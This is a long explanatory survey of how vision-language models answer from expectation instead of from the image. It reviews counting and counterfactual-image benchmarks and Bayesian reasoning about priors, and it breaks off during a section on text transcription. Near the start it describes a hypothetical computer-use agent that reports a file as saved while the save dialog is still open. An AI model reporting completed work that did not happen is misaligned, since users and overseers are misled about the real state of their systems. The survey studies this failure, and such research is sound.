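# Vision-language models that answer from expectation instead of the image or screen

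## What it means to answer from expectation, and how it is measured

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and operate software. When a picture differs from how its subject normally looks, the models often report the normal version, a weakness that is well documented. For example, if a photograph of a dog is edited to plainly show five legs and a model is asked how many legs the dog has, it will probably answer four. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked this question about 91 kinds of animal with an extra leg, and the leading models of the time almost never gave the right number.

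A similar-looking mistake can happen on a computer screen. Suppose a computer-use agent (a model that operates software by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes) has to save a document. It sends the keyboard shortcut for saving, and a dialog opens for entering the file name. The agent reports that it has saved the file, but the dialog is still open and no new file is on the disk.

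Both answers fit what usually happens but contradict what the image shows. Whether they have the same cause is much less certain, and the evidence about photographs is much stronger than the evidence about screens.

### From picture to answer

Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a projection layer and a language model. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers describing its content. The projection layer converts those lists into the format the language model uses for pieces of words, called tokens. The language model receives the converted lists, known as image tokens, in one sequence with the tokens of the question. It then computes a probability for every possible next token and produces the answer one token at a time. In LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model whose stages Vo and colleagues examined separately,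 the encoder's lists are 1,152 numbers long, the projection layer shortens them to 896, and the language model has half a billion parameters.

The language model draws on the image tokens through attention, which assigns a weight to each token in the sequence. When the model generates the number of legs, some weight falls on the words of the question, some on the patches that cover the legs, and some on the dog's head or the lawn behind it. Nothing in the design forces the weight onto the legs. Once the model has recognized a dog, it has enough information to answer "four", which is right for practically every dog.

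That readiness to produce "four" is a prior, meaning what a model expects from training before it uses the image. Much of it comes from text. Developers commonly start from a language model trained on a huge amount of writing, in which dogs have four legs, chickens have two, and the US flag has fifty stars and thirteen stripes. The model learns these facts, as it learns grammar, because they help it predict the next word. Training on captioned pictures strengthens the prior, since nearly every photographed dog has four legs.

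The usual answer (some papers call it canonical, others biased) is the one that is true of the ordinary version of the subject. A counterfactual image is altered so that the correct answer differs from the usual one. For an ordinary image the two answers are the same, so it reveals little about whether a model used the image.

### The loop of a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent runs such a model in a loop. A controlling program takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the user's instruction and, usually, some record of the steps so far. The model outputs an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. The program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and repeats the cycle until the model marks the task as finished. Some agents work from the pixels alone, but many also receive interface text, which is a machine-readable description of the screen.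 Examples are the page's code and the accessibility tree, the list of buttons, fields and their settings that an operating system keeps for screen readers.

At every turn the model has to judge the state of the interface, such as which switch is on, which window has focus, or what a field contains. The judgement right after an action matters most, because nothing else in the basic loop checks whether the action worked. Training leads the model to expect that save commands mostly save. The record of steps, which has no counterpart in the dog photograph example, makes the expectation more specific, since it lists a save command and perhaps the model's own earlier remark that this would finish the job. Such a remark can go stale, meaning that it was true or reasonable earlier but no longer matches the screen.

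Timing in the loop can also cause a wrong report. If the program captured the screenshot just before the dialog appeared, the model described its input correctly. A wrong report from an agent is therefore weaker evidence of a prior than a wrong count on a still picture, unless someone has kept the screenshot the model was given.

### When relying on a prior is reasonable

Using what one already knows is often sound. Bayes' rule gives the exact terms, and it is simplest in the form of odds:

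odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more probable this view would be if the dog had five legs than if it had four.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collection has 100,000 pictures of four-legged dogs and 100 of five-legged ones, so the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 for four legs. A murky view with something like a fifth leg in it occurs in 0.5% of the first group and 50% of the second, which makes it 100 times as likely when the dog has five legs. The view then appears 500 times among the four-legged dogs, where the extra leg is a shadow or a stick, and 50 times among the five-legged ones. The odds are still 10 to 1 for four legs, so anyone who answers "four" whenever the view appears is right ten times out of eleven.

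So "four" can be a reasonable answer, though wrong, when the picture is unclear, but not when it is clear. If the evidence favours five by a million to one, the same prior leaves odds of 1,000 to 1 for five. A fair test therefore needs images that people read without doubt, and its makers have to check that people do. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) showed each picture to 25 annotators for a few seconds and took the majority answer, which was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures.

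A check of this kind shows only whether the image is clear to people. If a model's encoder blurs thin legs together, the language model receives unclear input even from a sharp picture, and "four" may be the best available guess. Measurements inside the model are needed to tell whether the encoder lost the detail or the language model failed to use it.

Failed actions on a screen are far more common than five-legged dogs, so it takes less evidence to outweigh the expectation of success. If one save command in fifty opens a dialog (again an invented figure), the prior odds of success are only 49 to 1, and evidence of 100 to 1 for an open dialog would make the odds about 2 to 1 that one is open. A dialog is also large, sharp and designed to be noticed. Missing it is therefore much harder to justify by Bayes' rule than miscounting a dog's legs.

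### Accuracy, bias rate and the share of errors

Alzahrani and colleagues classify every answer about a counterfactual image as correct, usual, or wrong in some other way. They derive three measures from this classification.

- Accuracy is the correct answers divided by all answers.
- The bias rate is the usual answers divided by all answers.
- The share of errors that give the usual answer is the usual answers divided by the wrong answers only.

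The bias rate and the share of errors are easy to confuse. The bias rate is how often a model wrongly gives the usual answer, and the share of errors is the proportion of its mistakes that are of this kind. In *CounterCount*, averaged over 16 models, 49.5% of answers were correct, 39.1% were the usual answer and 11.4% were wrong in another way. The bias rate is thus 39.1%, while the share of errors is 39.1 out of 50.5, or 77%. The gap can be far wider, since a model that errs on two pictures in a hundred, both times with the usual answer, has a bias rate of 2% and a share of errors of 100%.

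The reasoning behind the share of errors appears in *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019). The paper argued that, without a prior, a model's wrong answers should be spread roughly evenly over the possible answers instead of following the frequencies in the training data. Wrong answers that cluster on the usual value therefore suggest a prior.

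The form of the question affects how strongly a concentration of errors on the usual answer suggests bias. On a yes/no question whose correct answer the alteration has reversed, the usual answer is the only definite wrong one, so it accounts for 100% of errors whatever their cause. With four options, one of them usual, pure guessing produces a bias rate of 25%, and one third of errors match the usual answer. Errors on open counting questions can also mislead, because people and models that lose count tend to be off by one, and on a five-legged dog, counting one too few gives the usual four. Alterations of two or more units therefore provide better evidence, and *CounterCount* includes some, such as a cat with two extra tails.

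### Four causes of a wrong answer

Even a clear excess of usual answers does not establish the cause, because at least four things can lead a model to report four legs on a five-legged dog.

To make the case that a wrong answer comes from the prior, testers first have to show that the model knows the usual answer, since a model that has never learned how many stripes a brand's logo has cannot default to that number. Vo and colleagues first asked about the unaltered subjects, and all five of their main models answered every question correctly. This check doesn't show that the models can count, though, because a model can say that an ordinary dog has four legs from memory.

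Weak counting can also cause wrong answers. In the studies of ordinary object counting that Alzahrani and colleagues review, accuracy falls as the number of objects rises, even where no usual number exists. A model can therefore miscount the nineteen lines of a Go board without relying on expectation. Testing with small numbers lowers this risk, and a comparison with plain shapes, which have no usual number, helps estimate how much remains.

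A model may also answer wrongly because it can't make out a detail. Vo and colleagues suggest that one reason models did worse on altered car badges than on altered shoe logos is that a badge may cover very few pixels in a photo of a car. They offer a similar explanation for the results on birds, whose legs are thin. Testing people on the same pictures can identify those that nobody can read, but not those where people can see a detail that the model's image encoder loses.

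Finally, misleading text may come with the image. A brand name printed above a logo is not false, but it brings the usual answer to the fore and so works through the model's prior. A question that includes the usual fact as a premise supplies the wrong answer directly. Outdated interface text does the same for an agent, and it carries some authority because such text is normally accurate. The Perception-Fusion Gap, a measure from the controlled tests on screens, isolates this last case.

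These causes also compound one another. Faint detail and unreliable counting both weaken the visual evidence, and by Bayes' rule, the weaker the evidence, the more the prior determines the answer. A test can therefore seldom trace a single wrong answer to one cause, but it can reduce the effects of the other three and count how many usual answers remain.

### Tests made before 2025

Researchers met the problem well before today's models existed, in visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about a photograph. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that many questions in the field's standard dataset could be answered correctly without the photograph. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see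 a" gave 87% accuracy, partly because the question writers could see the pictures and tended to ask about things that were in them. A model that received only the question reached 48.21% accuracy overall, compared with 60.36% for the best model that also received the image.

To remedy this, Goyal and colleagues had workers pair each question's picture with a second one, chosen from 24 similar photographs, for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Models trained on the old data scored lower on the new pairs, with the best falling from 60.36% to 54.22%. For 22% of the questions, however, the workers found no suitable photograph. One example Goyal and colleagues give is a question about the colour of a banana, which required a photograph of one that was not yellow. The method therefore failed on some of the questions where the prior is strongest.

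Pairing also did not stop a model from raising its score by relying on the answer frequencies in its training data, because the test data shared them. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) pointed out this problem and proposed testing on data where each type of question has a different spread of answers than in training.

Later tests used edited and computer-generated pictures to supply cases that earlier ones lacked. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,129 yes/no questions about 165 original images and 181 that people had altered by hand. One item uses a map with Delaware and Arizona swapped. Under the strictest scoring, a model had to answer a question correctly for every version of the image to get credit. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time, scored 31.42%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 scored 21.76%. The other thirteen models scored below the 15.60%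 achieved by random guessing.

Guan and colleagues also tried to separate errors caused by prior knowledge from errors caused by misreading the image. If a model was right about the original picture and gave the same answer on the altered one, they attributed the error to prior knowledge. By this and similar rules, prior knowledge accounted for 21.86% of GPT-4V's failures and misreading of the image for 46.17%, with the rest mixed. The division is less firm than it looks because the only possible answers were "yes" and "no". A model that did not notice the alteration would also repeat its old answer, and the rule would count that error as prior knowledge.

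*VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does more to rule out other causes. Each item pairs two statements, one of which is the usual fact, and a model passes only if it judges both correctly. The stages for a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword are as follows.

1. Knowledge: with an ordinary picture of the statue, does the model accept that it holds a torch and reject that it holds a sword?
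2. Perception: with the altered picture, does it confirm an object that is present, such as the statue, and reject an absent one, such as an umbrella?
3. Reluctance to contradict common sense: with the altered picture and a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword, does it follow the sentence?
4. The prior itself: with the altered picture alone, and an instruction to forget common sense, does it accept the sword and reject the torch?

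Only items on which a model passes the first three stages count toward its score in the last. This filter changes the ranking of models. Two open models, LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B, scored about the same on the raw final test, at 20.9% and 21.0%. On the items they had qualified for, LLaVA-1.5 scored 42.0% and InstructBLIP 14.6%. LLaVA-NEXT 72B failed nearly a quarter of the items it reached in the third stage. A failure to see the image cannot explain this, because the sentence beside the picture gave the answer. The second stage is the weak point of the design, since a model can confirm that the statue is there without making out what is in its hand.

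In both benchmarks, the questions themselves contain the misleading statement, which later researchers regarded as a flaw. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, describes HallusionBench as a set of plausible but false claims for the model to reject. Vo and colleagues object that this wording makes it impossible to tell how much of a wrong answer comes from the image and how much from the sentence. They instead ask "How many legs does this animal have?", which mentions neither the usual number nor the correct one.

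Models can answer from expectation even without a misleading sentence. With neutral wording, the best of the five newer models that Vo and colleagues compared in their main test averaged 20.25%. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 study, scored 89.8% on the last stage of VLind-Bench, but wording alone can't explain the gap, because judging a sentence about a sword is a different task from counting legs.

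## Counting tests with altered images

The neutral question about an animal's legs comes from VLMBias, a benchmark that Vo and colleagues built from seven groups of pictures. Most of its questions require counting, which suits the purpose because many familiar things have a fixed number of parts and anyone can check the answer.

### The seven groups of VLMBias

To make the animal pictures, Vo and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known animals. Google's image generator Gemini 2.0 Flash then drew each one from the side and added a leg. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept 91 animals (23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five). They made the logo pictures similarly, placing altered badges on cars and sports shoes. Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew an Audi badge with its normal four rings when the researchers asked for five, so it had a weakness similar to that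 of the models being tested.

The researchers used code to draw the other five groups. The flags have one star or stripe too many or too few. The chess pictures show the starting position of Western or Chinese chess with one piece missing or replaced, and the game boards have an extra or missing row or column. The optical illusions come in ordinary and altered versions. In the ordinary Ebbinghaus illusion, for instance, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, while in the altered version the two circles differ in size. The patterned grids are new designs with one odd cell.

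The benchmark's published size is 1,392 images, but this counts each of 464 pictures at three resolutions. Sixty-six of the 464 are ordinary optical illusions, which leaves 398 distinct altered pictures.

The models answered two counting questions about each picture, a neutral "How many" question and one worded like "Count the legs of this animal". The questions left out brand names, so the Nike swoosh became a "stylized curve". For the illusions, the models instead answered a yes/no question, such as whether the two circles are equal in size.

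The table gives the averages of the five main models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last column is 100 minus the other two.

| Group | Images | Correct (%) | Usual answer (%) | Other wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 273 | 2.12 | 94.14 | 3.74 |
| Logos | 207 | 6.13 | 92.99 | 0.88 |
| Flags | 120 | 9.25 | 88.92 | 1.83 |
| Chess pieces | 144 | 26.25 | 67.92 | 5.83 |
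| Game boards | 84 | 2.26 | 93.45 | 4.29 |
| Optical illusions | 396 | 50.87 | 49.05 | 0.08 |
| Patterned grids | 168 | 22.44 | 43.45 | 34.11 |
| Mean of the groups | | 17.05 | 75.70 | 7.25 |

The same five models answered every question about the ordinary pictures correctly, though that test was much smaller, with 132 questions about 66 pictures. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy ranged from 13.88% for GPT-4.1 to 20.25% for o4-mini.

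The wrong answers were also stable. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 five times each on the whole benchmark, and on average about 93% of a model's answers to a question matched its most frequent answer. In five attempts, the models answered only 26.55% of the questions correctly at least once. A model that made random counting errors would probably give different numbers on different tries. But stability doesn't prove that the prior is responsible, since a model that misreads a picture the same way each time would be just as consistent.

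### How far to trust the 17% average

The average of 17.05% overstates the models' performance in one respect. It gives the optical illusions the same weight as every other group, even though they are yes/no questions, on which guessing alone scores 50%. The other six groups average about 11.4% correct answers and 80.1% usual answers.

The illusion score also mixes the two versions of each picture. The models correctly judged 78.02% of the ordinary illusions and 23.74% of the altered ones, which averages out near chance. Using only the altered illusions would lower the benchmark's overall accuracy to about 13.2%. Sonnet 3.7 was unusual in doing better on the altered illusions (65.91%) than on the ordinary ones (42.68%), so a preference for the well-known answer does not explain its mistakes on the illusions.

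Vo and colleagues added a yes/no check to test whether the models could at least tell that something was unusual. For the animals, they asked, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right about every ordinary picture but only 25.11% of the altered ones. The researchers also showed the ordinary and altered animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" 11.76% of the time.

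I would expect both results to look bad for a model that generally tends to agree, even if it had no prior about legs.

 

The correct answer was "no" for every altered picture in both tests. Alzahrani and colleagues left yes/no questions out of their own benchmark because models tend to answer "yes". The first question also includes the usual number, while the counting questions do not. The yes/no results are therefore consistent with the counts but add little independent support.

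### An expectation that comes from the picture

The patterned grids differ from the other groups because no model could have learned them in training. Each is a square of 6 to 12 cells a side, filled with dots or tally marks. The number of marks per cell rises steadily from one at the edge to a maximum in the centre. The researchers broke the pattern in one cell, for example by removing a dot or adding a tally mark, and asked how many marks that cell contained.

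The models gave the number that fit the pattern in 43.45% of their answers, and these answers made up 56% of their errors. The expectation comes from the rest of the image, so it is not a prior in the strict sense.

Two features of the design weaken the result. The odd cell is off by only one, so a small counting error can produce the pattern's number. Neighbouring cells at the same distance from the edge also hold equal numbers of marks, so a model that read the next cell by mistake would give the expected number without relying on expectation. The models also gave far more scattered wrong answers on the grids (34.11%) than on any other group, which suggests that many had trouble finding or reading the cell. Software screens often have similar regular layouts, such as a column of switches with one set differently, but VLMBias contains no screens.

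### How well people do

Vo and colleagues tested 78 people on the animal pictures. Each person saw ten pictures, half of them altered, for a fixed time and then chose an answer from a list.

| Viewing time | Correct on altered animals (%) | Usual answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00 | 34.44 |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.00 | 17.50 |
| 1 second | 82.86 | 14.29 |
| 2 seconds | 93.75 | 5.00 |

People who get only a glimpse of the image also give the usual number, but much less often than the models, which gave it 94.14% of the time. People who had two seconds to look rarely gave it. The share of errors that match the usual number would be a poor way to compare people with models, because 80% of the few mistakes people made at two seconds also matched it.

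The VLMBias paper says in its conclusion that human accuracy on the benchmark is roughly 45% to 96%. That range comes from a study that tested only animal legs, and it reflects differences in viewing time, not in task difficulty. VLMBias therefore has no human baseline for counting the lines on a Go board or the stripes on a flag. Some of those items may be hard for people too, especially at a glance.

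### CounterCount

Alzahrani and colleagues designed CounterCount partly in response to these problems. They object that VLMBias makes only limited edits, such as adding one leg, and includes large counts and geometric shapes on which a model might fail even without a prior expectation.

Their benchmark has 554 pairs of pictures in 17 categories, from mammals and dinosaurs to food and currency symbols. For each pair, an image generator drew an ordinary subject, such as a giraffe with one head, then changed the number of one part, such as giving the giraffe five heads, while keeping the viewpoint, background and lighting the same. The researchers inspected every pair and regenerated any in which the change was unclear. Because both pictures in a pair are synthetic, an artificial look can't by itself explain why models do worse on one of them.

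The main test offers four answers: the correct number, the usual number and two others. For an image of a parrot with four legs, the choices would be two, three, four and five. In a second version, the model completes a sentence with a number instead of choosing from options.

People did about as well on the ordinary pictures (98.9%) as on the altered ones (97.5%), but both figures are higher than a single person would score. The annotators had first passed a trial in which six of ten pictures were altered, so they knew what to look for. The figures also come from a majority vote, which leaves out individual mistakes. If each of the 25 annotators independently had a 70% chance of being right (an invented figure), the majority would still be right about 98% of the time.

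The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but its 47.5% on the altered ones was slightly below average. The best two open models on the altered pictures were Gemma-4-31B, at 64.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B, at 62.1%. Both commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored lower than Gemma-4-31B. The models ran with reasoning switched off and a limit of 128 tokens per answer, so these scores reflect answers given more or less at once.

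CounterCount's average is much higher than VLMBias's, but the two benchmarks share no models and use different pictures and answer formats, so the difference does not measure progress. Scores on flags show how much the choice of items matters. Models scored 9.25% on the flags in VLMBias, which adds or removes a single star or stripe, sometimes among many. They scored 78% on those in CounterCount, where a typical item is a Japanese flag with two red circles.

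### Do the models simply count badly?

Weak counting could still explain most of these errors, and CounterCount provides some evidence for this. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the relevant part appeared twice to 20% when it appeared seven or more times. Alzahrani and colleagues found no such decline on ordinary pictures, presumably because a model can answer those from memory.

The distribution of the errors is harder to explain in this way, and it gives a rough estimate of how many errors come from the prior. The two other wrong options together drew 11.4% of answers, or 5.7% each. The usual option would also have drawn about 5.7% if it had been no more attractive, but it drew 39.1%. The excess is roughly 33 points, or about two thirds of all errors. The share of errors that match the usual answer is slightly higher, at 77%, because some of those would have occurred by chance.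 Results were similar without answer options, with 46.8% of answers correct and 39.3% matching the usual answer.

The estimate assumes that a miscounting model is equally likely to choose any wrong option. That may not hold when the edit adds a single part, as with the five-legged dog, so some of the excess could come from undercounting.

Pictures with a part removed help to show whether models give the usual answer because they undercount. A model that misses one leg of a three-legged dog should answer "two", not the usual "four". If undercounting caused the usual answers, they should be less common when parts are removed than when parts are added. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite. Models gave the usual answer for 64–67% of the pictures with parts removed and 22–36% of those with parts added, depending on how many parts had changed.

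Accuracy was low even when only one or none of the parts remained, although these should be the easiest numbers to count. When none remain, the question's wording may push models away from zero, since "How many red cheeks does this Pikachu have?" suggests that there are some. But asking how many legs an animal has doesn't suggest four rather than three.

The overall bias rate also depends on the mix of pictures, because the rate differs between removed and added parts. If the benchmark had included only removals, models would have given the usual answer about two thirds of the time instead of 39.1%. If the same difference held for software, agents would overlook a missing confirmation more often than an unexpected dialog, but neither benchmark tested this.

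The differences between categories support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Models gave the usual answer for 73% of the altered bugs and only 9% of the altered houses. Insects always have six legs, while houses vary in how many chimneys they have, so a model has less reason to expect a particular number of chimneys. But insect legs are also thin and numerous, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from a stronger prior and how much from a harder count.

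On VLMBias, GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested after their five main models, answered correctly for 84.72% of the altered chess positions and 4.76% of the altered animals. A general inability to count would not produce that gap, since a chessboard can hold about thirty pieces and the animals have at most five legs. However, the chess diagrams are tidier than the animal pictures, and some chess questions concern only one kind of piece, so those counts are small.

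In the other comparison, which supports the critic, the researchers had the small model LLaVA-OneVision-S tell four plain rectangles from five, a task with no usual answer. It was right only 65.52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On animals with four or five legs it scored 49.71%, and it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged ones. This model evidently counts badly and is also strongly biased towards answering "four" for legs. Neither benchmark includes a matching test with plain shapes for the leading models, so it is uncertain how much of their error comes from counting alone.

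The two causes are especially hard to separate when the numbers are large. None of the five main models answered any question about the altered Go boards correctly, and they may be unable to count the roughly nineteen lines in each direction. But if they were just miscounting by one in a random direction, they would give the usual number only about half the time, and it made up 93.45% of answers across all the game boards. The models probably could not count reliably and gave the number they expected instead. By Bayes' rule that can be a sensible guess, so these boards are weak evidence that models disregard what they can see, and the three-legged dogs are better evidence.

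### Larger and smaller models

The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on whether larger models do better. Vo and colleagues compared a small and a large version of each of two open models and concluded that larger models are more biased.

| Model | Correct (%) | Usual answer (%) | Other wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 12.15 | 58.96 | 28.89 |
| Pixtral Large (124B) | 13.60 | 72.31 | 14.09 |
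| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.62 | 52.56 | 30.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 13.87 | 67.94 | 18.19 |

The bias rate rose with size in both pairs, but accuracy fell only for Qwen2.5-VL and rose slightly for Pixtral. The kind of mistake changed most. The small models gave many scattered wrong answers, while the large ones mostly gave the usual answers instead. Vo and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more knowledge to fall back on. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that the larger models perceived less of the images. Neither version of either model got even 1% of the animals right, so accuracy on that group could hardly fall.

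Larger models generally did better in CounterCount, where Alzahrani and colleagues compared three sizes from each of four open model families. Accuracy rose and the bias rate fell with size in Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but Gemma 3 showed the opposite trend on both measures.

The age of the models may explain part of the disagreement. The three families in which the bias rate rose with size (Pixtral, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3) date from 2024 and early 2025, and the three in which it fell are all newer. A larger model can have a stronger prior and also use the image better, and developers may have improved the use of the image in recent models. Six families on two different tests are too few to establish this, and the benchmarks don't show which change in training would be responsible. Size is not enough on its own, since even the best model in CounterCount scored more than 30 points below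 humans on altered pictures.

### Results for newer models

Among the general-purpose models that Vo and colleagues tested, GPT-5 did best, giving the correct answer 30.72% of the time and the usual answer 57.36%. More than half of its lead over o4-mini came from the chess pieces. Grok-4 gave the usual answer less often, 54.32% of the time, but only 17.71% of its answers were correct, so it mostly gave other wrong answers instead. In the counting part of a separate benchmark, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the usual answer 84.5% of the time and the correct one 15.1%.

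A search in October 2026 found no VLMBias or CounterCount scores with reasoning switched on for the leading commercial models released since mid-2026. The recent CounterCount results for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were obtained with reasoning off, although people often use these models with it on. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning on for four open models, accuracy rose by only 3.8 points on average, but the effect may differ in commercial models with different training.

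ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* claims "industry-leading scores" for the company's Seed2.0 model on a benchmark it calls VLMsAreBiased, apparently VLMBias. A leading score on this benchmark can still be low. GPT-5 led the general-purpose models in the 2025 comparison but got more than two thirds of the answers wrong.

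## Tests with altered objects, colours and written text

Counting tests cannot fully separate reliance on expectation from poor counting. Tests that use pictures with a missing part, a changed colour or a misspelled word largely avoid this problem. Models often give the usual answer on these tests too, but how often they do so varies a lot, and with plain colours they mostly report what the image shows.

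### Five domains in one benchmark

GPT-5's counting result in *Seeing What Is Actually There* comes from PriVE-Bench, a set of 1,469 altered pictures in five domains, including counting. The object-existence pictures show objects missing a part they normally have. The fashion pictures have changed logos and monograms, and the common-object pictures have changes to familiar features, including colours.

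The medical pictures come from real brain scans. An MRI machine can image the same slice of a brain in several ways, which differ in how bright each tissue appears. The researchers took the tumour area from one type of scan and put it in the same place in another type, so that the tumour no longer matched its surroundings. The model has to notice the mismatch, so the task tests its reading of contrast rather than its ability to diagnose.

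The table shows average results across eight models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and six open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The last column was calculated from the published averages.

| Domain | Correct on ordinary pictures (%) | Correct on altered pictures (%) | Usual answer on altered pictures (%) | Share of errors that give the usual answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
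| Object existence | 84.2 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 92 |
| Counting | 83.1 | 17.0 | 77.9 | 94 |
| Fashion | 66.1 | 29.5 | 68.4 | 97 |
| Common objects | 85.7 | 53.9 | 45.5 | 99 |
| Medical scans | 53.4 | 34.6 | 59.2 | 91 |

The shares in the last column look like strong evidence of a prior, but they are inflated, because some of the questions are yes/no.

A more useful measure is how far the alteration changed the models' answers. The usual answer is the correct one for an ordinary picture, so the first column of figures also shows how often the models gave the usual answer on ordinary pictures. For missing parts, that rate fell from 84.2% on ordinary pictures to 43.3% on altered ones, and for common objects from 85.7% to 45.5%, so the models evidently used the altered detail in many of these pictures. In counting, the rate fell only from 83.1% to 77.9%. In fashion and medical scans it didn't fall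 at all, so the average model showed no sign of having used the altered detail. The comparison is rough because the researchers made several altered versions of some originals and only one of others.

The fashion and medical results may have little to do with expectation. Models did worst on the ordinary pictures in those two domains, which suggests that they had trouble reading the monograms and scans. Gemma-3-12B had the best score on the altered scans, 66.8%, but got only 31.1% of the ordinary ones right. A model that tended to report a mismatch regardless of the image would produce the same pattern.

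Individual models also differ widely. GPT-5 answered correctly for 85.1% of the altered common objects and 15.1% of the altered counts. Gemma-3-27B answered correctly for 21.6% of the same common objects and gave the usual answer for 77.4%.

These rates are probably higher than a neutral question would produce. In the main test, the prompt stated what is usually true before asking about the picture, and the researchers kept reasoning off or at the lowest available setting. They therefore describe the benchmark as a stress test.

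The researchers also showed the models the ordinary and altered pictures together and asked them to compare the two. Seven of the eight models improved overall. Average accuracy on counting rose from 17.0% to 29.1%, but accuracy on missing parts fell from 52.8% to 35.4%. The researchers suggest that seeing the complete object may have strengthened the models' expectation, or that comparing two pictures is harder.

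### Impossible relations and attributes

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of oddities with 300 pairs of generated pictures. A third involve unusual counts, such as a six-fingered hand. Another third involve unusual relations, such as a mouse hunting a cat or an upside-down house, and the rest involve unusual attributes, such as a blue banana or transparent wood. Each pair comes with a yes/no question and a four-option question whose options include both the correct answer and the usual one.

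The next table shows the four-option results, averaged over eight models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao families. The last two columns are calculated from each model's published accuracy and error figures.

| Kind of alteration | Correct on ordinary pictures (%) | Correct on altered pictures (%) | Usual answer on altered pictures (%) | Other wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 88.5 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
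| Relations | 95.5 | 73.6 | 20.3 | 6.2 |
| Attributes | 93.9 | 65.1 | 30.7 | 4.3 |

Accuracy was lowest on counts, but the models gave the usual answer most often on attributes, which require no counting. In Chen and colleagues' four-option results, the alteration lowered accuracy by an average of 28.8 points on attributes and 26.4 on counts, which doesn't support their description of counting as the most persistent source of lost accuracy. The wrong answers on counts were also more scattered, as one would expect if miscounting caused some of them.

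The models as a group did much better here than on PriVE-Bench or VLMBias. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the altered pictures with four options, at 81.67%, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.86% and GPT-5.4-mini 53.33%. In Qwen3-VL, the only family the paper compares with and without reasoning, the reasoning version beat the ordinary one at all four sizes, by 8 to 16 points. Even with reasoning, the smallest model wrote out a count of the fingers on both hands and found five on each, although one hand had six.

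The yes/no results are harder to interpret. A typical question is "Does the mouth have 2 rows of teeth and not 3 rows?" The correct answer is "no" for the altered picture and "yes" for the ordinary one, so a model that tends to answer "no" will score well on the altered pictures even if it doesn't detect the changes. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the altered pictures (90.33%) than on the ordinary ones (87.67%).

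Some of the items are also ambiguous. One shows a piece of foam, and the model must choose its density from "dense and heavy", "medium", "solid" and "light and airy". A photograph can't show density directly, and something dense may well be solid too. Another item's question is what is unusual about a pair of hands, and the benchmark uses the same question with the ordinary picture, where nothing is unusual. Chen and colleagues had people verify that each anomaly was clear, but their main results include no human score to compare with the models'.

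Scores on CDH-Bench also depend heavily on how researchers run it. Qwen3-VL-32B without reasoning got 46.0% of the altered pictures right in the original four-option test. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.3% for what appears to be the same model, and *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (Chen, Hu and Luo, 2026), a follow-up by three of the benchmark's makers, reports 66.5%. The follow-up used only 230 of the 300 pairs, but that cannot explain the whole gap. If the model had failed on the other 70, it would still have scored 51% on the full set.

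In the follow-up, Chen, Hu and Luo checked the model's prior more directly by asking it the same question without the picture and recording which option it preferred. When the model answered wrongly about the altered picture, it mostly chose that same option, which in most cases was also the correct answer for the ordinary picture.

Ling and colleagues go further and argue that the models detect the altered detail but answer from expectation anyway. When three models answered each question eight times, the chance of at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher than with a single attempt. This is weak evidence on its own, because random guessing among four options would produce at least one correct answer in eight tries about 90% of the time. There is stronger evidence in their other finding, that asking Qwen3-VL-8B to describe the relevant detail before answering removed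 a substantial part of its errors. This would be hard to explain if the detail had never reached the language model. In some of the remaining errors, the description itself was false. For example, the model described a chair floating in mid-air as resting on its legs on the rug.

### Reading what is written

Text matters more than animals or foam for a computer-use agent, because file names, totals and error messages are all text. A misspelled word is a natural counterfactual image, since a model that answers from expectation would report the correct spelling instead of the one shown.

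In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) had 13 vision-language models and four conventional text recognisers transcribe 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The pages are mostly typewritten, and microfilming badly degraded many of them. The researchers told every model that accepts free-form instructions to preserve the original spelling and not to invent missing text.

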